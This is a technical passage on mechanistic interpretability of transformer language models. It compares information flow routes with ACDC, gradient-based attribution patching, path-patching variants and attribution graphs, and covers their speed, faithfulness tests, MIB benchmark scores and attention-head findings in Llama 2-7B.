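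A component that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so its incoming edges fail the test as well. In effect, ACDC traces back from the prediction through the surviving edges, as Ferrando and Voita's search does. But ACDC tests an edge by measuring how much the output changes when the edge carries different information, while their search measures the share of a vector that the edge supplied.

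ACDC's tests also depend on one another, because each starts from a graph that already lacks the edges removed earlier. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, altering the first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Altering the second now destroys the answer, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first instead. Conmy and colleagues report one task where the order did affect the results. Information flow routes can include both heads and can't be affected by testing order, because all importances come from the same unaltered run.

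On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and all 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On the IOI task, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

ACDC's success depends heavily on how the output is measured. Conmy and colleagues tried many thresholds and calculated how well ACDC separated the edges of the published circuits from the rest, using ROC AUC, where a random ranking scores 0.5. With KL divergence, it scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than. With the measures the original researchers used (logit difference for IOI and probability difference for greater-than), it scored only 0.59 and 0.46.

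When ACDC used the logit gap, it never found the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the gap counts as an improvement. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold so low that it also kept many heads outside the published circuit.

### Where the factor of 100 comes from

On 50 IOI sentences, ACDC takes 8 minutes and finding the information flow routes takes 5 seconds, a ratio of 96. Ferrando and Voita took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues, who used an Nvidia A100 GPU. Ferrando and Voita don't name their own hardware alongside the comparison, so some of the difference could come from the machine or the code.

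The 8-minute run was also fast for ACDC. All 50 sentences came from one template, and Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single unit instead of giving its queries, keys and values separate connections. Treating heads this way leaves about 11,600 edges in GPT-2 Small. With separate connections there are 32,491, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). ACDC runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

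Finding the routes is only 96 times faster than running ACDC, even though it takes one forward pass and ACDC takes up to 11,600. This is probably because the forward pass takes up very little of the routes' 5 seconds. If ACDC tested every edge, its 8 minutes work out at about 0.04 seconds per test, and each test includes a forward pass on all 50 sentences. Most of the routes' time must then go on scoring. A 15-token prompt has 17,280 sub-edges in GPT-2 Small, so 50 such prompts have 864,000, each with a vector of 768 numbers to compare with a sum.

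The advantage over ACDC should grow with the size of the model. Llama 2-7B has about 543,000 edges between components, counted in the same way, and each test would require a pass through a far larger network. Longer prompts reduce the advantage, though, because they add many more sub-edges to score.

The two times are also for different outputs. ACDC returns one circuit for the whole batch, while tracing the routes gives 50 separate graphs. Explaining individual predictions with ACDC would mean running it once for each sentence, which would increase the routes' speed advantage, but anyone who wants a circuit for the task would have to combine the 50 graphs.

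### Estimating patching effects from gradients

The obvious way to speed up ACDC is to estimate the effect of each patch instead of measuring it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, did this for edges a few months before Ferrando and Voita's preprint appeared. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the approximation

effect of patching ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

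Here e is the vector an edge carries on the base prompt, e′ is the vector it carries on the altered prompt, and L is the measure of the output, such as the logit gap. The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which L changes as each number in e changes. The formula assumes this rate stays constant from e to e′.

Suppose an edge carries (3, 1) on the base prompt and (1, 2) on the altered one, and the gradient of the logit gap is (0.5, 0.2). Patching the edge changes its value by (−2, 1), so the gap should change by about −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8.

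A single backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, gives the gradients for all edges at once. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. It then averages the absolute scores over the pairs and keeps the edges with the highest ones. (Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. But ACDC tests each edge once, so the number grows only with roughly the square.)

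Ferrando and Voita's timing comparison leaves out EAP, which needs three passes to their method's one. That difference is small, so the factor of 100 fairly describes the speed gap with ACDC but overstates the gap with patching methods in general.

EAP's approximation can be crude. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with real patching on a task where a small four-layer model has to complete the documentation of a Python function. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. EAP still matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, though the published circuits were made by hand and are an imperfect standard. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining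 edges.

### What EAP-IG and AtP\* correct

EAP can miss an edge's effect when the gradient is zero. Suppose the logit gap equals the value an edge carries, up to a maximum of 3.5. The edge carries 6 on the base prompt and 1 on the altered one, so patching would lower the gap from 3.5 to 1. But the gradient at 6 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov fix this by combining EAP with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, runs the model on a series of blends between the altered prompt and the base prompt, and averages the gradients:

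score = (e′ − e) · (g₁ + … + g_m)/m

Each g_k is the gradient at that edge when the input is k/m of the way from the altered prompt to the base prompt. The method blends the tokens' vectors, because there is no word halfway between "John" and "Alice". In the example, if the edge's value moves in equal steps, five blends give it the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. The score is −5 × 0.4 = −2, reasonably close to the true −2.5.

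Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes at most about five times as long as EAP. On each of six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, higher than EAP's, and its circuits were at least as faithful.

Blending also makes KL divergence usable. When nothing has been altered, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge and EAP can't rank the edges.

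The highest-scoring edges in the whole graph may not connect to one another. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had so many dead ends that nothing was left after Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov removed the components without inputs or outputs. Information flow routes avoid this problem because the search runs backward from the prediction, so every edge it finds leads there.

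Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) looked for other cases where gradients miss an important component. They used Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and scored individual components at each token position instead of edges. They found two common causes of failure, and their method, AtP\*, corrects both.

One cause is attention that has nearly reached its limit. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 10 and "John" a score of 0. If patching the key at "Mary" lowers its score to 0, the attention weight on "Mary" falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 10, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.0005. AtP\* instead recomputes the attention weights exactly with the altered query or key, and uses gradients only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

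The other cause is cancellation. A component may have a direct effect of 5 on the output and an indirect effect of −4 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5, the estimated total is 0 and the component seems irrelevant. AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −5, the estimate is 5, so the average is no longer zero. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

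Kramár and colleagues check the resulting scores by going down the ranking and actually patching the top components, which exposes any that the estimate overrated. Underrated components are a more serious problem because this check misses them. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect could still have gone unnoticed.

The same procedure could use information flow routes as its first stage, then use patching to check the heads they contain. Patching would remove generic heads, but it wouldn't recover heads that the importance score misses, such as those that matter because they redirect another head's attention. AtP\* has an advantage here because it scores queries and keys separately.

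### Do the faster methods still need templates?

*Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey of interpretability methods, says attribution patching reduces the need for human supervision. That is true of the search, where a gradient replaces the patching experiment, but researchers still have to supply an altered prompt and decide which output to measure.

An experiment by Kramár and colleagues suggests that patching from an arbitrary passage is technically feasible. Besides carefully matched prompts, they tried two unrelated fragments of ordinary text, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations. The gradient estimates were only somewhat less efficient at finding the components with the largest patching effects. It is much less clear what the results would mean, since the two fragments differ in almost everything and patching would pick up all those differences at once. Interpretable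 results probably still require matched prompts, so Ferrando and Voita's objection to templates still applies.

### Accelerated Path Patching

Another way to save time is to patch fewer components. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use pruning, which normally serves to make models smaller, to discard unpromising heads before the search begins. Accelerated Path Patching has four steps:

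1. Score each head with FLAP, an existing pruning method that combines the size of the head's weights with statistics of its activations, and discard the lowest-scoring heads.
2. Do the same with a contrastive version of FLAP, which uses the difference between the activations on the original and altered prompts.
3. Merge the two sets of surviving heads.
4. Run automated path patching on the merged set.

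The program prunes heads until just before performance drops sharply. It needs both sets because the contrastive score discards some heads that the task requires but that behave almost identically on the two prompts. Ordinary FLAP can keep these heads.

Andersen and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in two GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the method used 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model.

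The accelerated search was somewhat less accurate than full path patching. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it found 18 of the 21 heads that full path patching found, plus one other. Its circuit preserved 82% of the logit gap, compared with 97% for the circuit from full path patching. Over all tasks and models, the accelerated search found about 64% of the same heads. Andersen and colleagues report an average performance of 70.4% for the accelerated search and 76.0% for full path patching, though the individual results they list for full path patching average 74.6%.

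They also tried pruning alone, which is more relevant to information flow routes. In GPT-2 Small, ordinary FLAP needed much larger circuits to match the performance of path patching. In these circuits, it kept statistically prominent heads and often dropped task-specific ones. FLAP's score is quite different from Ferrando and Voita's, but both measure a head's contribution without intervening on the model.

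Accelerated Path Patching is still far slower than the gradient methods because it patches every remaining head. It also covers only attention heads, so it would miss the feed-forward blocks that compare the years in the greater-than task.

### Attribution graphs

All the methods so far treat whole heads, feed-forward blocks or neurons as their smallest units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) divide the computation into features, which are patterns of activity that people can often describe in a few words, such as "a person's name". They build a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward blocks for a more interpretable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to reproduce the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features.

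An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another on a single prompt. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making such graphs, calculates the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the part of the original computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. If much of the effect on "Mary" comes from error nodes, the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained.

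An attribution graph, like the routes, needs only one prompt and no altered version of it. Unlike the routes, it traces back from a particular output token, so the graph for "Mary" can differ from the graph for "John". ACC++ also works back from a chosen output without a contrast. Of the three methods, only an attribution graph breaks down the feed-forward blocks, at least approximately, and can show which inputs a block responded to.

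This extra detail depends on the replacement, so somebody has to train a transcoder for each model before tracing prompts in it, and *circuit-tracer* works only with models that already have one. Each model needs this training only once, so it matters less to someone studying thousands of prompts in a popular model than to someone looking at a new one. Ferrando and Voita's method works on the original weights and doesn't need a transcoder.

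The replacement may also produce the right output by different means from the original. *circuit-tracer* lets users set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's release announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps behind an output.

### The methods side by side

The table shows the usual form of each method. The number of passes is per prompt, or per pair of prompts if the method also requires an altered prompt.

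| Method | Passes through the model | Altered prompt needed? | Output token chosen? | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | No | No | What one head carries between two positions; whole feed-forward blocks |
| ACDC | 1 forward per edge tested, after 1 to store activations | Yes, unless patching with zeros | No with KL divergence; yes with a logit gap | Connections between components |
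| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Yes, or a group of tokens | Connections between components |
| EAP-IG | About 5 times as many as EAP | Yes | Optional, since KL divergence also works | Connections between components |
| AtP\* | 2 forward and 1 backward, plus under 2 forward for attention, 1 backward per layer and 1 forward per component checked | Yes | Yes | Queries, keys, values and outputs of heads, or single neurons, at each position |
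| Accelerated Path Patching | A few for pruning, then several for each remaining connection tested | Yes | Yes, or a group of tokens | Attention heads |
| Attribution graphs | Depends on the number of active features; someone must first train a replacement model | No | Yes | Features, input tokens and error nodes |

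## Whether the selected routes cause the prediction

Ferrando and Voita report no experiment, in either the preprint or the published version of their paper, that shows whether the routes cause the prediction. They didn't remove the routes from the model and measure the output, or keep the routes and remove everything else. Their evidence is that the routes contain many of the heads that other researchers had found by patching.

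Others have since used interventions to test simplified or adapted versions of the method. Removing traced attention edges damaged predictions far more than removing random ones. But circuits built from the importance score reproduced the models' behaviour poorly, and in two models they did worse than random circuits on IOI.

### Two ways to test a set of edges

One test keeps the selected edges as they are and gives every other edge the value it carries on an altered prompt. If the model still scores "Mary" above "John" by about the same margin, the selected edges are sufficient. The other test alters only the selected edges. If the margin disappears, the prediction depends on at least some of them. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind a model's answers to individual prompts, uses both tests.

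Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measure the result of the first test like this:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's performance on the base prompt, b′ is its performance on the altered prompt, and m is its performance when only the circuit's edges keep their normal values. Suppose the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the base prompt and 0 on the altered one. A circuit that preserves a gap of 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8.

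The score can go above 1 or below 0. For example, leaving out the heads that lower the correct name's logit might raise the gap to 4.2, for a faithfulness of 1.2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a negative score means the circuit does worse than a model with every component ablated. A reasonable method of scoring edges can still produce a circuit that doesn't work. The same paper used EAP, the gradient-based estimate of patching, to select circuits containing 5% of the edges. In 17 of 59 cases, the circuit's faithfulness was below 0.3 on the same kind of data it came from, and in four it was zero or less.

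Removing the selected edges is an easier test to pass. The appendix to *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, warns that removing only part of a circuit can easily reduce a model's performance, so a large drop doesn't show that a method has found the whole circuit. The results in *Query Circuits* fit this warning. Several methods produced circuits that differed in how well they worked alone, but removing any of them left the model about equally broken.

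### Why overlap with known heads is weak evidence

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared circuits from EAP and its refinement EAP-IG with reference circuits that researchers had found by intervention. They found that both methods recovered most of the same components but that the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful, and they concluded that overlap can't replace measuring faithfulness. They wanted to include information flow routes, but the two projects ran at about the same time and there was no public code for the routes yet.

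Overlap with the published circuit can mislead on the IOI task. Suppose a method finds 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, for a recall of 85%, and misses only the four S-inhibition heads. Those four heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so if they carry values from a prompt in which no name repeats, little would make the name movers favor "Mary". A set that lacked four backup heads instead would have the same recall but might work almost perfectly.

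Counting heads also ignores the connections between them. A circuit could contain all 26 heads and still fail the test because it lacks the edges that pass information between heads. Low overlap doesn't prove that a circuit fails, either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a circuit with only 13 of the IOI heads preserved nearly all of the logit gap.

The overlap that Ferrando and Voita found is still some evidence that the score is connected to causes. Patching had shown that those heads affect the answer, and a score with no such connection would be unlikely to select them so regularly. But their comparison can't show whether the rest of the routes matters, or whether the routes as a whole produce the prediction.

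### Self-repair

Ferrando and Voita object that self-repair interferes with patching, citing *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

Disabling part of a model can make that part seem less important than it is. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers copy the name when the model runs undisturbed. When researchers disable them, backup name movers take over, so the name movers seem to matter little.

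Layer normalisation can have a similar effect without any backup heads, because doubling a vector doesn't change the normalised result. If a head adds (2, −2) to a vector that already holds (2, −2), it supplies half the sum, but the next component receives the same input with or without the head.

Ferrando and Voita's method measures contributions without intervening on the model, which is an advantage when the question is what contributed to a sum on a particular run. It is like a meter on the cable of a lamp that runs on mains power, with a generator that starts if the mains fails. The meter correctly shows that the mains is powering the lamp. Switching the mains off would suggest that the mains doesn't matter, because the generator would keep the lamp on.

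We can't tell from importance scores whether the model would still predict "Mary" without a given head, or which heads to disable to change its answer. People usually have these questions in mind when they ask whether a component caused a prediction.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled one, is also a poor reason to skip testing the routes as a whole. It is mainly a problem when researchers disable components one at a time. In a test that keeps only the routes, every edge outside them carries a fixed value from the altered prompt, so nothing outside can compensate. In a test that removes the routes, backup components could compensate and make the routes look less necessary than they were. A large drop would therefore be convincing evidence that the routes were necessary, but a small one would be hard to interpret.

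### Removing traced edges from the model

The closest thing to this test on a trace from a single forward pass comes from Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*. They use a simpler score than Ferrando and Voita's, and they check each trace by intervening on the model:

1. Run the model once. Score every attention edge by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the source's value vector. Ignore edges from the start-of-text marker and from a position to itself.
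2. Keep the 15 highest-scoring edges into the position where the model makes its prediction.
3. Go to the positions those edges came from and keep the strongest edges into them in the same way, for up to four hops.
4. Set the attention weights of all the kept edges to zero, rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again, and measure how far the score for the right answer falls.
5. Do the same with ten random sets of edges, each as large as the traced set.

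The researchers tested IOI and induction, which here means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "The cat sat. The cat" with "sat". For IOI they measured the drop in the logit gap between the two names, and for induction the drop in the correct word's logit. They counted a prompt as a failure if removing the traced edges reduced the measured value no more than removing random edges did. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of task and model.

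| Task | Model | Average number of edges removed | Drop with traced edges removed | Drop with random edges removed | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
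| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |

The differences are large. In a 15-token prompt, 195 edges would be about 1% of all attention edges in GPT-2 Small. Manvi and Tajreen suggest that the failures happen when the trace follows a strong but irrelevant edge, the path is longer than four hops, or high attention doesn't reflect a causal effect.

They also report that their traces nearly always included three heads known from work on induction (4.11, 5.5 and 5.8), while other known heads in later layers appeared only sometimes. So removing a set of edges can do great damage even when the set includes only part of a known circuit.

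The comparison with random edges favors the method. Manvi and Tajreen point out that the traced edges carry far more attention than random ones, because the score selects for large weights. Removing them would disrupt the model more even if the trace had failed to find where the answer came from. Manvi and Tajreen expect a smaller gap with random sets that have the same total attention, but they didn't measure how much smaller.

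Position probably matters too. In a 15-token prompt, only 15 of the 120 source-target pairs per head lead into the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The trace starts there, while most random edges lead to other positions. Edges into earlier positions in the last layer can't affect the prediction at all. A fairer control would match the total attention and the target positions.

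The rescaling in step 4 may inflate the drop as well. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and the start marker 0.3. If the trace contains only the edge from "Mary", removing it and rescaling raises the weight on "John" to 0.25. The head then stops copying the correct name and copies more of the wrong one. This could help explain why the drop of 5.30 in GPT-2 Small is larger than the average gap of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own IOI sentences.

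This experiment doesn't test the ALTI score, which compares each contribution with the sum it enters. Manvi and Tajreen measure the value vector before the head's output matrix transforms it into the vector that the head writes. Their graph also leaves out feed-forward blocks and residual edges. In their tests on induction in GPT-2 Small, attention weights alone worked nearly as well as the product, which suggests that the details of the score matter little for passing this test. They tested the traced edges only by removing them, so the result doesn't show that those edges could produce the answer without the rest of the model.

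The check takes about a dozen forward passes per prompt, compared with 145 for patching each head of GPT-2 Small once. Researchers could run the same check on Ferrando and Voita's routes with little extra compute.

### The importance score on MIB

MIB does test the importance score, under the abbreviation IFR, but in a graph whose nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks instead of successive states of the residual stream. It applies Ferrando and Voita's formula to the vector a component takes as input, and divides the importance among all the earlier components that contributed to that vector. A head in GPT-2 Small's tenth layer has 118 such sources: the starting vector, 108 heads and 9 feed-forward blocks. In the original graph, a single residual edge carries everything these sources added at the head's own position.

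The benchmark also builds circuits of fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, instead of using a threshold. Most methods in the benchmark take the highest-scoring edges, which doesn't work here because the importances entering each node add up to 1. A head in the first layer has only one source, the starting vector, so that edge always gets an importance of 1, however little the head matters. The benchmark therefore searches back from the logits one edge at a time, as s-Trace does.

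At each size, MIB replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt and measures faithfulness. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two summary scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, because the circuit should behave like the full model rather than outperform it.

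A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the edges would get a CMD of 0.75, about the same as random circuits. The table gives the CMD for every combination of task and model on which the benchmark tested the routes. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC contains school science questions. "EAP with averages" replaces activations with their average over the dataset when scoring edges, and EAP-IG uses altered prompts.

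| Task | Model | Random | Information flow routes | EAP with averages | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
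| MCQA | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The benchmark paper describes the routes as significantly better than random in most cases. They beat random circuits in eight of the eleven rows, but in two of those the difference is 0.03 or less. They do best on arithmetic. On IOI in Llama-3.1, their CPR is only 0.09, while circuits that recovered nothing at any size up to half the model would score 0.25. Some of the circuits must therefore have had negative faithfulness, which means that using them was worse than replacing everything. The IOI results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 are also poor on a separate test set with new names and objects. On the harder science questions,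 the routes lose only slightly to random circuits on the main test set, but on the separate one they score 0.53 and random circuits score 0.75.

Some of the gap to EAP-IG may arise because the benchmark tests circuits with altered prompts, and EAP-IG uses the same kind of prompts to choose its edges, while the route method doesn't. "EAP with averages" doesn't use altered prompts either, yet its CMD is still lower than the routes' in every row, which suggests that the prompts don't explain the whole gap. EAP also uses the gradient of the logit difference between two particular answers, whereas the routes' importance score doesn't depend on the answer.

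On CPR, however, the routes beat "EAP with averages" in seven of the eleven rows. For CPR, the benchmark selects the edges with the highest positive scores, rather than the largest scores of either sign. The comparison therefore depends on whether the goal is to find what supports the right answer or to reproduce the whole behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer.

The benchmark also includes a six-layer model that its researchers trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. They used ROC AUC to measure how well each method separates that circuit's edges from the rest. The routes and EAP-IG both scored 0.71, while a random ranking scored 0.44. Patching every edge individually scored only 0.28, although its circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small had a CMD of 0.02, the best of all the methods. These results come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but they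 are another reason not to infer faithfulness from agreement with a known circuit.

These results are evidence against using the importance score to rank connections between components across a dataset. They are weaker evidence about Ferrando and Voita's own graphs, which cover one prompt at a time and split each head's output by source position. The closest test of single-prompt use is Kervadec and colleagues' experiment on individual text fragments, in which edges selected by a score adapted from the same proximity formula preserved the output less well than edges selected by plain vector length. Two quite different adaptations have therefore done badly when researchers removed everything outside the selected edges.

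Newer methods have improved on the benchmark's best results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One team combined several gradient-based scores with a method that learns which edges to remove. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. Information flow routes have no equivalent filter because their importance scores are never negative.

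### Removing one path at a time

One of those eight methods intervenes on whole paths, which makes it a natural complement to a method that traces routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), measure what a single path from the input to the logits contributes. For a path that goes from component a to component b and then to the logits, they calculate

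Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

x_a and x_b are the inputs of the two components and f_a and f_b are the functions they compute. Δa removes a's output, but only from the input of b. Δb is the resulting change in b's output, which they add to the final vector before computing the logits. Every component outside the path still receives the original values. In a second version, they replace a's output with its value on an altered prompt instead of removing it.

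Suppose that b receives 3 from a and 2 from elsewhere, and outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. Its output is normally 1. Without a's contribution, b receives 2 and outputs 0, so Δb is −1. Attribution would credit a with 60% of b's input, but b's entire output depended on a. IPE captures this because it reruns b without a's contribution.

Edge patching is less specific. If an experimenter changes what a sends to b, b's new output reaches every later component, so the measured effect includes all the paths that continue from b.

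There are too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits, as Ferrando and Voita do. They extend a path only if the part they have found so far has an effect above a threshold. This assumes a complete path never has a larger effect than the part nearest the logits, which can fail when contributions cancel. If one path into a component raises the logit by 5 and another lowers it by 4.9, the component's total effect could be only 0.1, and the search might abandon both.

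On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. To enter the method on MIB, Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that use it. The CMD scores compare with the routes' like this:

| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | IPE, path removed | IPE, path replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
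| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

In GPT-2 Small, most of IPE's lead over the routes comes from using an altered prompt. When IPE removes paths without using a contrast, its lead is much smaller. This supports the view that part of the routes' poor score comes from the benchmark's reliance on contrasts.

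In Qwen-2.5, neither version does much better than the routes. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges, because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. A lower threshold might fix this but would also slow the search. Using information flow routes to propose paths and IPE to test them could reduce the number of interventions, although it would miss any path that the importance score had already excluded.

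## What the method found in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita also used their importance score where there was no published circuit to compare with. They ran Llama 2-7B on ordinary web text, without choosing a task or writing a template. Some attention heads were important on almost any text, and others mainly on code, arithmetic or languages other than English.

These results are correlations between importance and the kind of text in a single model. Other researchers have run experiments relevant to two of the findings by intervening on parts of Llama 2-7B.

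### Which tokens the model processes alike

The main experiment used 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. At every position, Ferrando and Voita recorded how much each head and each feed-forward block contributed to the residual stream. They added up each head's importances from all source positions, so the record doesn't show which tokens the head read from. Each token gets a list of 1,056 numbers, one for each of the 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks.

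They then plotted the lists as points on a flat map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar lists close together. Colouring the points by part of speech showed that function words such as "the", "of" and "and" formed a separate cluster for each part of speech. Content words mostly shared one large cluster, with verbs somewhat apart from nouns. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the model's processing of content words depends more on the wider context.

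They also write that one could infer a function word's part of speech "rather accurately" from its list, but they don't report an accuracy. The clusters may partly reflect individual words. "The" and "a" make up most of the determiners in English text, so determiners would cluster even if the model had a separate pattern for each common word and no pattern for determiners as a class.

Tokens that begin a word also separated clearly from tokens that continue one. This explains why numbers formed two clusters, one of first digits and one of later digits.

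Colouring the same points by the part of speech of the next token gave a less orderly map. Ferrando and Voita think this is because the lower layers process the input in a general way, while the upper layers prepare an output that depends on much more than part of speech. However, they took the next token from the text rather than from the model's own prediction, which they acknowledge adds noise. This noise affects only the next-token map, so the comparison slightly favours the input token.

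At τ = 0.01, heads in the lower layers passed the threshold more often than heads in the upper layers, and feed-forward blocks also became less important with depth, except for the last one, which was highly important. Ferrando and Voita expected the general decline because they think the upper layers do more specialised work.

Part of the decline could come from how importance is calculated, because it measures a block's share of the residual stream, which may grow as blocks add to it. Suppose a block's output has an ℓ1 norm of 50 and its entries have the same signs as those already in the stream. If the stream had a norm of 450 before the block, the block's importance is 50/500, or 0.1. If the stream had a norm of 4,950, the same output has an importance of only 0.01. Plotting the sizes of the outputs next to their importances would show whether importance falls because the outputs shrink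 or because the stream grows.

### Previous-token and subword-merging heads

Two kinds of attention head were among the most important on ordinary text. Researchers had found both in machine translation models in 2019 by looking at attention weights. Ferrando and Voita defined them by their contributions instead, because a head can give a large attention weight to a very small vector.

A previous-token head is one that, in at least 70% of cases, puts more than half of its influence on the token just before the current one. Llama 2-7B has several, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers.

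A subword-merging head collects the earlier pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Suppose "unbelievable" becomes "un", "believ" and "able". The definition has two conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, when the current token continues a word, more than half of the head's influence comes from earlier pieces of the same word. At "able", these pieces are "un" and "believ".
- In at least 70% of cases, when the current token begins a word, the head's total influence is no more than 0.005%. At "un", it should contribute practically nothing.

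The second condition rules out previous-token heads, which could easily meet the first. At "believ", the only earlier piece of the word is also the previous token. But at "un", a previous-token head would still read from the word before, so it would fail the second condition. Ferrando and Voita also exclude previous-token heads explicitly.

The model has several subword-merging heads in its lower layers, and they too are among the most important heads there. Ferrando and Voita point out that these heads are important only for later pieces of words, and that this explains why the two kinds of token separate on the map. But subword-merging heads are unimportant for first pieces by definition, so the only findings are that such heads exist and that they rank high. Ferrando and Voita give no reason for setting the threshold at 70%, and they don't report how many heads would qualify at 60% or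 80%.

A limit of 0.005% is 200 times lower than the threshold for the routes. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, but it can still contribute this little if it attends mostly to a token with a small value vector. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that works similarly. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text marker, which has the smallest value vector, so it adds very little. A subword-merging head could do the same at the start of a word.

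### The first period in a text

One group of 826 punctuation tokens lay apart from everything else on the map, and 823 of them were the first period in their text.

At these periods, nearly every head and feed-forward block has an importance close to zero, except in the first and last few layers. Even with τ as low as 0.01, the routes pass through most of the model along residual edges alone. Ferrando and Voita report that, until the last three layers, the period serves as the start-of-text marker for later tokens. They illustrate this with one attention map, for head 3 of layer 18. After the first period, that head divides its attention between the marker and the period.

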